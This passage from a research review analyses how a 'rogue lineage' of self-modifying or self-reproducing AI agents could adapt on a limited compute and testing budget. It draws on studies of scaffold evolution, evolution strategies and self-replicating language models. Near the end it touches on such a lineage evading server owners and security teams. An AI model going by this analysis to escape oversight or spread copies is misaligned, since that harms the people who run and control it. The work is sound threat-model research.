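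Some items are also more informative than others. If nearly every scaffold passes an item, it can't show which scaffold is better. EvalAlloc therefore rates each item by $4p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the share of scaffolds that pass it, and lowers the rating when there are few results. Before this adjustment, an item that half of the scaffolds pass is rated 1, and one that 95 percent pass is rated 0.19.

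Luo and colleagues checked both ideas on the 24 runs with full testing, where they knew every scaffold's score on all 300 items. They replayed each run as if most scaffolds had attempted only 60 items, and counted how often the partial scores correctly ordered two scaffolds whose full scores differed by at most 0.03. Guessing would get half of these close pairs right:

| Items used | Close pairs in the right order (%) |
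|---|---|
| Random, different for each scaffold | 62.6 |
| Random, shared | 64.9 |
| Informative, different for each scaffold | 67.4 |
| Informative, shared | 73.2 |

Sharing random items helped only slightly, so the variance formula explains only part of the improvement. The combination did best but still got more than a quarter of the close pairs wrong.

### How EvalAlloc works

EvalAlloc tests the first ten working scaffolds on all 300 items to find out which items are informative. It tests each later scaffold on 60 items. All later scaffolds share 54 of these, and the program picks the other six separately for each scaffold from the items that currently look most informative. With 80 working scaffolds, this stage takes 3,000 + 4,200 = 7,200 task runs, or 30 percent of the 24,000 needed to test every scaffold on every item.

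The informative items aren't a representative sample, so a raw score on them can't be compared with the full scores of the first ten scaffolds. EvalAlloc estimates the results on the missing items with a statistical model like those used to score school exams. The chance that scaffold $c$ passes item $i$ is

$$q_{ci} = \text{logistic}(\mu + \eta_i + b_c + u_i \cdot v_c)$$

where $\mu$ is a constant, $\eta_i$ reflects how easy the item is, $b_c$ how good the scaffold is, and $u_i \cdot v_c$ whether the scaffold is unusually good at this kind of item. The program fits the item values on the first ten scaffolds and then keeps them fixed, so that early and late scores stay comparable. In the replays, this more than halved the error in choosing the ten best scaffolds so far, compared with raw averages.

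The final round of successive halving reuses every result from the search and runs only the missing tests. The last eight scaffolds all get a full test, so the winner is chosen using real results.

In tests with ShinkaEvolve, Luo and colleagues also removed parts of the method one at a time. Removing the final selection lowered the average score by 0.017 and the cost from 43.8 to 27.4 percent. The score fell on all four benchmarks, and differences between seeds affect this comparison less because it used the same search runs. Replacing the informative items with random ones lowered the score by 0.029, and removing the statistical model lowered it by 0.012. These two versions needed new runs, so chance may explain much of the difference.

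Counting task runs also overstates the saving in computing. On ShinkaEvolve, EvalAlloc used 52 percent as many task runs as full testing but 65 percent as many tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes. Better scaffolds tend to use more tokens per item, and informative items are slightly longer than average. On AdaEvolve, EvalAlloc used 45 percent as many tokens as full testing, although one full-testing run that used unusually many tokens lowered that figure.

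### Spending the savings on more variants

Every run had 80 proposals, so the experiment doesn't show whether a lineage would improve faster if it spent the savings on more variants. If each scaffold cost half as much to test, the same budget would cover about 160. If the lineage only picked the best of them, the selection intensity would rise by about a tenth, from about 2.4 to 2.7. It could also use the extra scaffolds for more generations, each building on the last. But Luo and colleagues found that most of the improvement came early in the search, so another 80 proposals might add less than the first 80.

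Giving the search more reliable scores didn't clearly help either. On DROP with ShinkaEvolve, raising the search budget from 30 to 40 percent of the full cost did not raise the final score, and lowering it to 20 percent gave about the same score. This agrees with the flat peak in the earlier best-of-$K$ example.

### Simple searches against code evolution

A lineage could also save effort by using a simpler search. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) compares programs such as ShinkaEvolve with two much simpler methods. Random sampling generates many separate solutions with a language model and keeps the best one. Sequential sampling prompts the model with a random selection of earlier programs that ran successfully, generates new ones, and repeats this for a few generations. Neither method uses scores to choose which programs to build on.

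On nine mathematical problems, with $20 per problem for each method, random sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four, and sequential sampling did so on six. ShinkaEvolve was run only once per problem because the experiments were expensive. Rewriting one problem to let the search cover more kinds of solutions improved all three methods' results more than switching methods did. A computer can check solutions to these problems exactly and at almost no cost. ShinkaEvolve wrote and tested 25 to 40 candidates per dollar, and most of the money went to writing them.

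Agent scaffolds are much more expensive to test. Gideoni and colleagues put the price at $1 to $10 per scaffold and estimate that an earlier system spent $300 to test about 50. To keep the price down, researchers typically use only about 100 questions, including repeats. On problems from the AIME, an American high-school mathematics competition, every search method chose a scaffold whose accuracy fell by more than 10 points on the next year's problems. Majority voting, which asks the model several times and takes the most common answer, lost only about 5 points, which suggests that harder problems caused about half of the scaffolds' drop. It also did better on the new problems than any scaffold the searches had found.

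When Gideoni and colleagues repeated the tests ten times, ShinkaEvolve's scaffold was no better than the one from random sampling. Because scores during the search were noisy, it had mostly picked scaffolds that scored well by luck. More testing would have helped, but reducing the standard deviation to half a point would take more than 60 attempts at each question, over 20 times the usual cost.

They recommend a cascade instead. Giving the longer test to only the top fifth of the scaffolds roughly halves the cost of the search. With this cascade and a scoring rule less sensitive to lucky runs, random sampling found a scaffold that beat all the others and did about as well as a majority vote over ten answers.

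These results seem to contradict those of Luo and colleagues, who found that a search without scores did worse. The difference may arise because a harmful change in an evolving lineage without scores can pass to every later version, while random sampling starts afresh each time, so a bad program has no descendants.

### Testing a million variants in one batch

Scaffold tests are slow because each scaffold has to carry out whole tasks. Tests of changes to a model's weights can be much faster. *Evolution strategies* are methods that test many randomly changed copies of a model and then combine what they learn into one new model. In each round, the program adds small random changes to all the weights, scores each copy and updates the parent:

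$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta + \frac{\alpha}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} Z_i\,\varepsilon_i$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the parent's weights, $\varepsilon_i$ is the random change in copy $i$, $Z_i$ is how many standard deviations that copy scored above the average, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the step. Copies that scored below average have a negative $Z_i$, so the parent moves away from their changes, and none of the copies is kept.

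Earlier work had used thousands of copies per round for networks with at most a few million weights. Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, needed only 30 for language models with up to 8 billion weights. On their main task, Countdown, where the model must reach a target number by doing arithmetic on a few given numbers, a 3-billion-weight model improved from 10.0 to 60.5 percent. The best result with reinforcement learning, the usual method, was 32.5 percent. The program stores a random seed for each copy instead of the whole model, and regenerates the changes from the seed when it needs them.

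Making a separate set of changes for every weight is still slow, because the hardware has to load a different version of the whole model for each copy. Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*, solved this with simpler changes. Most of a model's weights form large tables, or matrices. Their method, EGGROLL, changes a matrix $W$ by the product of one column of random numbers $A$ and one row $B^\top$. For an input $x$, the changed copy then computes

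$$(W + \sigma AB^\top)x = Wx + \sigma A(B^\top x)$$

where $\sigma$ is the size of the change. All copies share the same $W$, and the second term takes little work. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, a copy needs 8,192 random numbers instead of almost 17 million.

With large populations, this made training about a hundred times faster, and the hardware ran at up to 91 percent of its speed when only generating text. On eight GPUs (graphics processors), copies of a 7-billion-weight model could write 8,192 answers at once, compared with 256 for a common reinforcement learning method. The largest population was 1,048,576 copies of a tiny model on a single GPU, with each copy predicting only 100 characters before the next update. The trained model predicted text better than one of similar size trained in the ordinary way on the same amount of data per step, but took about 180 times as many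 GPU-hours.

EGGROLL tests every random change twice, once added to the weights and once subtracted. *EGGROLL, Unrolled* (Kaya and Hashemi, 2026) describes an even faster version that tests each change only once and compares its score with the average score of the other copies. With a 14-billion-weight model, this version completed about 523 updates in 29 hours, compared with 200 for EGGROLL, and accuracy on a set of mathematics problems rose to 52.8 percent, compared with 44.7 percent for EGGROLL.

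Kaya and Hashemi used the time they saved to run more rounds, which provides the comparison missing from the scaffold experiment. Their version did significantly better in 11 of 14 settings when both methods had equal time, but the two were nearly always indistinguishable when they ran the same number of tests. So the faster test sped up adaptation here by allowing more updates.

### Why long tasks don't fit in large batches

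Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026), in *The Evolution Strategies Paradox*, trained a model on small Sudoku puzzles over 500 updates. Each update tested 30 copies of the model on 800 puzzles each, which produced 24,000 scored answers. A whole run of 80 scaffolds would use the same number with full testing. Sudoku answers are short, and a program can check them almost instantly.

Coding tasks would make the same procedure very expensive. At nearly 6 cents per task run, the price in the 2026 rerun of the Darwin Gödel Machine, one update would cost about $1,300, and 500 updates about $670,000. (The price includes making the agents.)

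Long tasks also use up memory, because most language models store intermediate results for all the text they have read, separately for each copy. Sarkar and colleagues mainly used a type of model whose memory use doesn't grow with the length of the text, so more copies fit on each GPU. Far fewer copies of a coding agent that reads many files would fit. Each copy would also need its own sandbox, and the copies would finish at different times, so parts of the hardware could sit idle.

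Smaller batches or more hardware allow longer answers. Sarkar and colleagues let a 14-billion-weight model write up to 5,000 tokens per answer. Its accuracy on the 2024 AIME problems rose from 13 to 30 percent after 12 hours on 32 GPUs.

Populations are much smaller when every member needs its own long training. *Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models* (2026) compares a population of 8 models with one of 16 on a set of puzzles. Within 66 hours, the larger population reached 82.1 percent on the validation questions and the smaller one reached 80.4 percent. Doubling the number of models, and presumably the computing power, raised the score by less than 2 percentage points.

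For a rogue lineage, a test on a hundred characters of text would also be a very poor proxy for fitness.

### Averaging instead of picking a winner

Dailey and colleagues found that all 30 copies can be worse than their parent while their weighted average is better. A lineage that replaced the parent with the best copy would get worse at that point, but averaging kept improving the parent for hundreds of updates.

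The number of weights explains this. A random change to 7 billion weights has a small useful part, which points in the direction of improvement, and a huge useless part. The useless part usually does some harm, so every copy scores below the parent, but copies whose changes point slightly in the right direction score less badly than the others. In the average over $N$ copies, the useful parts add up, while the useless parts largely cancel and shrink in proportion to $1/\sqrt{N}$. The model improves even though, with 30 copies, the useless part of an update is still about 15,000 times as long as the useful part.

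Dailey and colleagues also tried taking a small step in the direction of the best of the 30 copies. This worked, but clearly less well than the average, because it uses only the winner's random change and discards the results of the other 29 tests.

Averaging also changes how best to divide a testing budget. In their simplified model, the expected gain from one update is approximately

$$\text{gain} = \alpha\, r\, g - \frac{\alpha^2 Q}{2N}$$

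where $r$ is the test accuracy, $g$ is how steeply the score rises in the best direction, and $Q$ measures the harm done by random changes. With the best step size $\alpha$ for each population, the gain is proportional to $N r^2$. Applying this to the earlier example with 10,000 pass/fail task runs gives a very different picture from picking a winner:

| Variants tested | Tasks per variant | Gain from picking the best (points) | Relative gain from averaging |
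|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 2.4 | 1.0 |
| 25 | 400 | 2.5 | 1.6 |
| 100 | 100 | 1.9 | 2.2 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.8 | 2.6 |

With averaging, testing many variants roughly works best, because the errors in their scores cancel out along with the useless changes. However, even an unlimited number of variants would give no more than 2.6 in the last column. The total number of task runs sets that limit, so it still matters more than the number of copies.

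One part of the thesis needs changing for this case, because in this model the gain from averaging can grow in proportion to the budget, while the gain from picking a winner grows very slowly. The proportional growth can't continue for long, because the formula only holds for small steps. When Dailey and colleagues kept the step size fixed, the gain per update leveled off at about 30 copies.

The number of copies needed varies between experiments. *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that a model with half a billion weights needed at least 32 copies to keep improving on school mathematics, while using 16, 32 or 64 copies made little difference for two larger models. In *Reward-Aware Population Scaling of Evolutionary Strategies in LLM Fine-Tuning*, Cho and Han (2026) got improvements with only two copies after they stopped rescaling the scores in each round,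 though they don't claim that two are always enough.

Selecting among random weight changes can also work if each test takes little compute. In *Neural Thickets*, Gan and Isola (2026) tested up to 5,000 random changes to a language model, kept the best 50 and let them vote on each answer. With 200 GPUs, testing 2,000 variants of a 7-billion-weight model took 3.2 minutes, or about 19 GPU-seconds per variant, and gave 70 percent accuracy on Countdown. The vote of 50 did much better than the single best variant, so combining many variants helped here too. But on school mathematics, more of the gain came from putting answers in the required format (19.0 points) than from solving problems the original model had got wrong (12.3 points).

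A lineage can average weight changes because they are lists of numbers. A lineage that evolves its scaffold still has to pick the best variants or have a model merge the code, because it can't average source code in the same way.

Averaging may also make it harder for one variant to benefit from a flaw in the test. When Qiu and colleagues rewarded a model only for short answers, reinforcement learning sometimes produced meaningless symbols, but evolution strategies did not. They suggest that a single copy that exploits the flaw has little effect unless similar copies also score well. But if the flaw rewards many similar changes, averaging would still move the model toward exploiting it.

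## Agents that choose their own changes without task scores

A programmer who notices that a tool hides error messages can fix the tool without trying 80 alternatives on 60 tasks each. If AI agents could judge changes to their own code this way, the number of variants they can test would matter much less. Three studies from autumn 2026 examine how well this works. In two, the agents ran no benchmark tasks during the search, and in the third, they predicted the test results before running the tests.

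### How direction can replace testing

In the earlier best-of-$K$ example, all of the gain came from picking well among variants. If the average variant is already better than its parent by $\mu$, the expected gain becomes

$$\text{gain} = \mu + \kappa_K \times \text{test accuracy} \times a$$

where $\kappa_K$ is the selection intensity and $a$ the spread of true fitness. The best way to spend 10,000 task runs in that example gained 2.5 points. An agent whose average change is worth 2.5 points gets the same gain from a single untested change.

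Choosing changes better also reduces the number of tests a lineage needs. If a share $q$ of variants are improvements, the lineage must test $1/q$ variants on average to find one, which is about seven at 15 percent and 1.3 at 75 percent. Passing a test also becomes stronger evidence that a variant is an improvement. Suppose a test passes 80 percent of improvements and 20 percent of other variants. The share of passing variants that are improvements then rises from 41 percent when $q$ is 15 percent to 92 percent when $q$ is 75 percent.

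Showing an agent its failures doesn't guarantee that its changes will fix them. The Darwin Gödel Machine usually picks a failed task at random and uses that task's log to inform a change. If the log guided the change, the child should solve that task more often than the parent's other failed tasks. In a check of 145 such changes in the public logs, the child solved the chosen task in 12 cases, while chance alone would have given about 16. The check would probably have detected an advantage of 8 percentage points, so any real advantage was probably smaller than that.

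### Combining changes by reading the code

Ren and colleagues built a system called ELITE that never runs its variants on benchmark tasks. In each generation, a language model reads the agent's source code and proposes seven improvements, each addressing a specific weakness. Seven copies of the agent each make one of the changes. The model then compares the results, studies the most promising ones in full, and writes a single new agent that combines the changes that work together.

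For example, one child changed the command tool so that it reported whether a command had failed, but the tool still hung when a command printed a lot of text. Another child fixed the hanging, but its tool didn't report failures. The combined version returned all 100,000 lines of a command's output along with the correct error code.

So the system used the code itself as information instead of task scores. It still used resources to propose, write and read the changes, and it ran short scripts to check that each child compiled and loaded its tools. The combined agent also had to complete a few simulated tool calls. If it failed, the parent stayed in place for another generation.

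After ten generations, the researchers tested the final agents on 60 SWE-bench Pro tasks and on 50 tasks each from SWE-bench Verified and Polyglot. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the averages over three runs were:

| System | Pro (%) | Verified (%) | Polyglot (%) | Task runs in search | Hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 60.0 | 64.0 | 64.0 | | | |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 86.7 | 63.3 | 62.7 | 810 | 43 | $45 |
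| Huxley-Gödel Machine | 88.3 | 65.3 | 64.7 | 800 | 16 | $30 |
| ELITE | 85.6 | 73.3 | 69.3 | 0 | 5 | $8 |

ELITE came within three points of the other systems on Pro, even though those systems had used the same 60 tasks to guide their search. On the other two benchmarks, every ELITE run beat every run of the other systems. With Qwen-3.7-Plus, ELITE improved from 33.3 to 45.6 percent on Pro, which was 3 to 4 points behind the other systems, and it again led on the other benchmarks. It cost about $20, compared with $125 and $90 for the other systems.

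At the reported pace, ELITE attempted about 80 variants per DeepSeek run at about 10 cents each, compared with $1.80 each for the Darwin Gödel Machine. A lineage that ran no test tasks improved about as much as lineages that ran 800, which seriously challenges the thesis.

But most of the improvement came early. In one run the researchers analyzed afterwards, six of the first seven children scored between 76.7 and 83.3 percent on Pro, up from 60.0, and the seventh scored 3.3 percent. The first combined agent reached 81.7 percent, and four more accepted updates added only 5 points. The starting agent could edit a file only by rewriting all of it, so it probably had several faults that any good programmer would notice. There is little need to test changes when six of seven help this much.

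Ren and colleagues also applied ELITE to a better starting agent, the established coding scaffold mini-swe-agent with Claude Opus 5.5 as its language model. The agent's Pro score rose from 71.7 to 83.3 percent over six accepted updates, and its scores on the other two benchmarks rose by 8 and 6 points. This was a single run, but it is evidence that the method can do more than repair poor scaffolds.

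The researchers also tried testing each of the seven children on 30 Pro tasks and keeping the best one, instead of combining them. This raised the Pro score to 91.7 percent, but the scores on Verified (70.0) and Polyglot (62.0) were lower than ELITE's. The testing takes 210 task runs per generation, or about $115 over ten generations at the Darwin Gödel Machine's price per task run. The differences could be chance because there was only one run, but they suggest that testing mainly raised the score on the benchmark used for the tests.

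Quick checks were essential. Without these scripts, the average scores fell to 59.4, 51.3 and 45.3 percent, all below the starting agent's. ELITE therefore still pre-screens its variants, although the checks establish only that an agent runs, not that it does its work well.

### Learning from the work of self-modification

The agents in *SelfSearch* (Yang, Kong and Jo, 2026) instead read records of earlier sessions in which agents had edited themselves. Each record contains the agent's reasoning, tool calls, tool results and code changes. If an agent had trouble finding something in a long file, its successor might build a better search tool.

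Two lineages ran for ten generations. Agents in the "capability" lineage were told to create new tools that overcome observed limitations, and those in the "adaptive" lineage were told to find better ways to change course when a plan fails. Each lineage could read the other's latest records. The search used compute for these editing sessions, including any checks the agents chose to run on their own code, but not for benchmark tasks.

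Yang and colleagues ran the search once with GPT-5.6 Sol and once with DeepSeek V4 Pro. They then tested the final agents with a cheaper model from the same family, on 120 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, 60 from its multilingual version, and the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1, which agents solve through a command line. The scores in percent were:

| Benchmark | GPT, start | GPT, capability | GPT, adaptive | DeepSeek, start | DeepSeek, capability | DeepSeek, adaptive |
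|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 75.0 | 77.5 | 75.0 | 81.7 | 86.7 | 86.7 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 53.3 | 60.0 | 58.3 | 68.3 | 66.7 | 73.3 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 43.8 | 55.1 | 44.9 | 65.2 | 73.0 | 71.9 |

Ten of the twelve results improved, one stayed the same and one got worse. Most gains were only a few tasks, so chance could explain many of them individually, though probably not the overall pattern. With a higher reasoning setting, the DeepSeek capability agent solved 82.0 percent of Terminal-Bench tasks, matching the best of nine scaffolds in a public comparison.

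The search without task scores cost $6.52 with GPT and $4.03 with DeepSeek. Two score-guided searches cost $7.53 and $12.35 with GPT, and $7.90 and $8.59 with DeepSeek. Yang and colleagues compared the results on the multilingual tasks and on the 110 Verified tasks that hadn't guided the search. Both DeepSeek lineages from the search without scores reached 87.3 percent on Verified, compared with 81.8 and 86.4 percent for the score-guided searches. On the multilingual tasks, one of these lineages tied with the better score-guided search at 73.3 percent, and the other did worse than both score-guided searches. The results with GPT were also close.

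But the score-guided searches tested each variant on only ten tasks. At a pass rate around 80 percent, a ten-task score has a standard error of about 13 points, far too large to detect typical improvements. SelfSearch therefore matched searches that relied on imprecise scores, and the comparison doesn't show how it would do against a search that did more testing.

The records seem to have helped a little. Without them, the two lineages' average score on Verified was 2.1 points lower with GPT and 2.9 points lower with DeepSeek. Scores were also 1.7 and 2.9 points lower when the original agent made all the edits.

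Self-editing is still a proxy test, because it exposes only the problems that come up during editing. In the last five generations, eight of the ten changes by the GPT lineages concerned a tool for reading the session records. Neither final agent used that tool on any of the 269 benchmark tasks. The agents got better at studying their own history, which helped with further editing but not with the tasks. Other tools were useful for the tasks as well, such as one for viewing selected lines of a file, which the GPT agents used on about 40 percent of tasks.

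### Forecasting the test result

*Predict Before You Modify* (Xie, Xu and Jiang, 2026) adds a forecaster to HyperAgents, an existing system of self-modifying agents. Before the system tests a change, a language model reads the code and estimates how the new agent will do on each task. On coding tasks, for example, it gives separate probabilities for solving the task, producing a wrong solution, failing to finish and producing nothing. If the predicted average is below the parent's actual score, the agent gets one chance to revise its change.

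Every five generations, the agent uses past forecasts and results to rewrite the forecasting program. The new version replaces the old one only if it predicts the next five results better.

The system tested every child, whatever its forecast. Xie and colleagues used the forecasts only to improve candidates before testing, whereas dairy breeders used predictions from the DNA test to skip most progeny tests. Both kinds of prediction depend on the results of earlier tests.

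Each experiment ran for 40 generations, with five repetitions. The experiments covered four domains: programming exercises from Polyglot, predicting whether a conference had accepted a paper, designing rewards for a simulated walking robot, and grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. For programming, OpenAI's o3-mini solved the tasks, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 made the changes and forecasts. The other domains used GPT-4o and GPT-5.4.

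On Polyglot, a child first attempted 10 tasks and went on to the full set of 60 if it solved at least four. Forecasting raised the share of children that got this far from 5 to 45 percent, so the system needed about two children to get one promising agent instead of 20. But most of that increase didn't depend on the forecasts, as these figures for programming show:

| Version | Average pass rate of children (%) | Children reaching the full test (%) | Tokens per run (millions) |
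|---|---|---|---|
| No revision | 17.0 | 5.0 | 49 |
| Always revises, without a forecast | 29.3 | 35.0 | 139 |
| Revises after a poor forecast | 29.5 | 45.0 | 170 |
| Always revises, with a forecast | 36.5 | 57.5 | 208 |

(The first two columns of figures are medians over five runs, and the last is a mean.)

Simply asking the agent to reconsider its change raised the share from 5 to 35 percent. The forecasts may have added to this, but the evidence is weak. Xie and colleagues measured progress by the best score so far, averaged over the 40 generations. On this measure, selective revision with forecasts was 4.4 points ahead of revision without them, but the 95 percent interval, −6.5 to +9.3, includes zero.

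Better variants also led to more testing because more children reached the full test. At the rates in the table, 40 children attempt about 500 tasks without revision and about 1,300 with forecasts. The forecasting version used over three times as many tokens in total. Its advantage over HyperAgents in average best score was 46 percent for equal numbers of generations, but only 10.9 percent for equal numbers of tokens. On 166 new exercises, the best agents' median gain over the starting agent was 13.3 points with forecasts and 5.4 points with plain HyperAgents.

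Part of the forecaster's knowledge carried over to a new domain. A forecaster that had learned from paper review and robotics improved final accuracy on new mathematics-grading tasks by 4 points compared with a fresh forecaster. A lineage could perhaps spread the resources spent on earlier tests over several later problems this way. It would still need results from the new domain to check whether the forecasts were any good there.

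### Harm is harder to predict than benefit

An agent that skips testing must predict what its changes will break as well as what they will fix. Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Harness Engineering*, had GPT-5.4 improve a coding scaffold over ten rounds and predict how each round of edits would affect the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2. The model predicted 51 percent of the tasks that its edits fixed but only 11 percent of the tasks they broke. Random guesses would have caught 11 percent and 5 percent. An agent that relied on such predictions would be much too optimistic about its changes.

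A fix can also do more harm than good. In a controlled experiment by He, a small model, Qwen3-4B, was given a question it had got wrong and the correct answer, and was asked to revise its general instructions. The revised instructions fixed that question 52 percent of the time and other failed questions 27 percent of the time. But the overall score fell by 19 points on average, because the changes broke nearly a third of the answers that had been right. Many of the new errors were in the length or format of the answers.

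When He planted faulty rules in the instructions beforehand, revisions raised the score by 5.4 points on average. Reasoning about a change seems to work best when many failures have one cause that the agent can find and fix. This fits ELITE's large early gains. A frontier model would probably break fewer answers than Qwen3-4B did, but prompting it may still not be enough. *Harness-R1* (2026) reports that frontier models' scaffold edits often look reasonable but give unstable gains, and sometimes lower the score, when nobody reruns the agent.

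Without task scores, errors can go undetected and build up. In the ELITE run that Ren and colleagues analyzed, two of the five accepted updates lowered the Pro score, and the system could not detect this. If each accepted change had a 10 percent chance of introducing a lasting fault, the chance of at least one such fault would be 65 percent after ten changes and over 99 percent after 50. In the experiments of Luo and colleagues, scaffold searches without testing did much worse than searches with it.

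Agents can find some errors without task scores. In generation 5 of the DeepSeek search, one SelfSearch lineage shortened long lines in its search results by cutting out the middle, which could hide the text it was looking for. The other lineage saw this in the session records and fixed its own version in generation 6. The first lineage reproduced the fault and adopted the fix in generation 7. The lineages could find this fault because agents search files when they edit themselves. A fault that affected only a web browser or a payment system would have gone unnoticed.

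### What would count as escaping the test budget

*The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) proves that no program that always reaches a decision can accept exactly those changes that are improvements. The proof constructs an agent that runs the judging program on itself, then behaves badly if the program accepts it and well if the program rejects it, so either decision is wrong. The theorem applies to judging by task scores as well as by reasoning, so it doesn't favor either. The paper also constructs a series of changes that each raise the score on a limited test while true performance falls.

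A realistic standard for escaping the test budget is therefore that, for the same total cost, an agent improves as fast as one that tests its variants well, and keeps doing so after it has fixed the obvious faults. Its judgment need not be perfect, but it must manage without forecasts learned from earlier task scores. If more testing no longer improved its results on new tasks, the number of variants tested would no longer limit its adaptation.

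ELITE comes closest to showing that agents can keep improving without task scores. It did better on new benchmarks than two systems that tested their agents, and it cost less. But ELITE and SelfSearch each ran for only ten generations, which is too few to tell whether they would keep improving, and Xie and colleagues never stopped testing. According to the survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), nobody has established how much outside information an agent needs to keep improving.

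In all three studies, the researchers needed task scores to tell whether the agents had improved. A lineage can improve without scores, but they help it choose between agents. The two GPT lineages of SelfSearch ended with agents that solved 55.1 and 44.9 percent of Terminal-Bench's 89 tasks. Running both agents on all the tasks cost less than $4, compared with $6.52 for the whole search. A lineage could therefore make most of its changes by reasoning and test only a few finished agents.

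How well this would work for a rogue lineage depends on what it is trying to improve. An agent can see from its source code that a tool hides error messages, but it can't use the code to predict which server owners check their electricity bills or what a security team will do after finding one copy.

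## Small language models that reproduce on a fixed compute budget

A lineage could also evolve without benchmarks, with variants persisting only if they reproduce. This tests fitness itself instead of a proxy. It needs no separate test, because every copy is tested when it tries to reproduce, but the attempts still use compute. Hintze let small language models evolve this way and measured how much each attempt used.

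### A model that recites its own building plan

These models can't read their own weights. Each one has instead memorized a short text, its genome, which is a program for building and training another model. The cycle has four steps:

1. The parent receives a fixed phrase as a prompt and writes out its genome, one character at a time.
2. A control program runs this text, which sets up a new network with random weights.
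3. The new network trains on the same text until it can recite it.
4. The control program gives the new model the same prompt, and the cycle starts again.

The text is therefore both a building plan and what the child memorizes. The mathematician John von Neumann proposed the same arrangement for self-reproducing machines. A language model picks each character partly at random, so it sometimes writes a wrong one, and these errors are the mutations. A child that learns the altered text passes it on. A child is *viable* if its text still runs and produces a trained model.

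The first version was the minimal model. Its mutants all failed to reproduce because nearly all its text was code. One child, for example, saved its model under a misspelled file name, so the control program couldn't find it. Hintze then added comments, which the models copy but never run. A mutation in one comment appeared in all 20 children of the mutant and in all 20 offspring of one of those children, so the models inherit mutations.

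Claude Opus 5.5 wrote the original genomes. When Hintze gave other models a description of the task, five of nine flagship models and two of seven open-weight models wrote a genome that worked for at least two generations. None of the 18 smaller models did.

### One hundred models, about ten parents

For the main experiment, Hintze deliberately started with a model that was poor at copying itself. It had about 27,000 weights and learned so slowly that only 5.5 percent of its offspring were exact copies. In its genome, 48 lines of simple arithmetic determined its size, learning rate and training length. A mutation in one of these lines usually changed the model a little instead of killing it.

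The population had 100 places, and every model received the same computing budget $B$. Training the model itself used up $C$, and each offspring cost a fixed amount $R$. A viable model could therefore have

$$k = \left\lfloor \frac{B-C}{R} \right\rfloor$$

offspring, where the brackets mean rounding down. The budget was 40 TFLOP (trillion arithmetic operations), the original model's training took 15.6, and an offspring cost 1. That gives (40 − 15.6)/1 = 24.4, or 24 offspring.

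The control program then pooled all the offspring and drew 100 at random for the next generation. A full population writes 2,400 offspring, so 2,300 of them never run. The population can therefore test at most 100 variants per generation, and each test takes a whole training run. Writing a copy doesn't test it, so the number of copies a population can write is a poor guide to the number it can test.

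Most of those 100 also failed. In generations 1 to 3, only 7 to 12 of the models were viable. If ten models leave all the offspring in roughly equal numbers, the variance in offspring number is about 10, and the formula from Deffner and colleagues gives an effective population size of about 10. Even if all 100 models had reproduced in the other 13 of 16 generations, the harmonic mean would be only about 37. The census size stayed at 100 throughout. (A memory failure also cost 39 of the original models their offspring, but the other 61 still wrote far more than the 100 that the next generation had room for.)

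Two mutations rescued the population. Each deleted a line break between two lines of arithmetic, which disabled both lines:

| Model | Training cost (TFLOP) | Offspring | Exact copies among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 15.6 | 24 | 2 |
| With the first mutation (generation 2) | 18.5 | 21 | 12 |
| With both mutations (generation 3) | 14.5 | 25 | 21 |

The first mutation made the network slightly larger. Training then took more compute, so the budget allowed three fewer offspring, but the model made six times as many exact copies. The second mutation raised the learning rate. After 16 generations, 92 percent of the offspring were exact copies, and all 88 viable models carried both mutations.

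Ten parents were enough because the mutations gave a sixfold advantage, which was unlikely to be lost by chance even in such a small population. A 2 percent advantage could easily have been. The shortage of competitors also helped. Ten viable models produce about 240 offspring for 100 places, so if a mutant made 12 exact copies, about five would get a place on average. In a full population, the average would have been only 0.5.

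The success also reduced the number of new variants. When 5.5 percent of offspring are exact copies, about 95 of the 100 places go to new variants. When 92 percent are exact copies, only about eight places do, and the rest of the budget goes to running texts that have already been tested.

An earlier experiment shows the same gap between copies and variants on a larger scale. In *Self-replicating artificial neural networks give rise to universal evolutionary dynamics*, Shvartzman and Ram (2024) evolved a population of 1,000 networks for 6,000 generations. Each network copied a 100-bit description of its own design and learned to recognize handwritten digits, and those that recognized digits better had more offspring. The run produced about six million networks but only 126,158 different descriptions, an average of about 21 new ones per generation. At 17.5 minutes per generation, it would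 have taken about 73 days on eight GPUs. Over the 6,000 generations, 24 mutations took over the population.

Some mutations also competed with each other, which biologists call *clonal interference*. Three descriptions that carried the same spreading mutation each reached 60 to 75 percent of the population at some point, but none took over completely. Without sex, two helpful mutations in different branches of the family tree can't combine, so one branch has to displace the other, and testing more variants helps less.

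### Extinction of the fastest copiers

In an earlier run, Hintze had used a proxy for reproduction. The control program chose parents in proportion to their speed, $1/C$, on the assumption that a model that uses less compute can make more copies. Then a mutation destroyed the arithmetic lines of one model, so that it hardly trained. It used almost no compute, and in generation 17 it took 99 of the 100 parent draws. But a model has to memorize its text to write it out, so none of this model's offspring could reproduce, and the population died out in generation 18.

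The mutant must have needed extremely little compute to train. If only one model carried the mutation and the others all used the same amount of compute, it would have had to train on just over 1/10,000 of that amount to expect 99 draws. Under the budget rule, such a model would have written 39 offspring instead of 24. All of them would have been sterile, so its line would have ended in the next generation.

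According to the wrong-target theorem in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, natural selection can slowly correct a faulty test, but this population had hardly any models that could still reproduce for selection to act on.

Selecting for speed is safe if the test also checks fertility. In another run, Hintze followed a single line of descent and scored each candidate by $A^2/C$, where $A$ is the share of its offspring that are viable. The compute needed for a copy fell from 60 to 0.0026 TFLOP, a factor of more than 20,000, and the models could still reproduce. They lost their attention layer, which relates different positions in a text to each other, because a model can output one fixed text without it.

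This test took more compute because the control program had to train six offspring of each candidate to estimate $A$, which meant about seven training runs per candidate instead of one. The speed test avoided those six extra runs, but the population died out because the test did not measure $A$.

### A perfect controller in 107 steps

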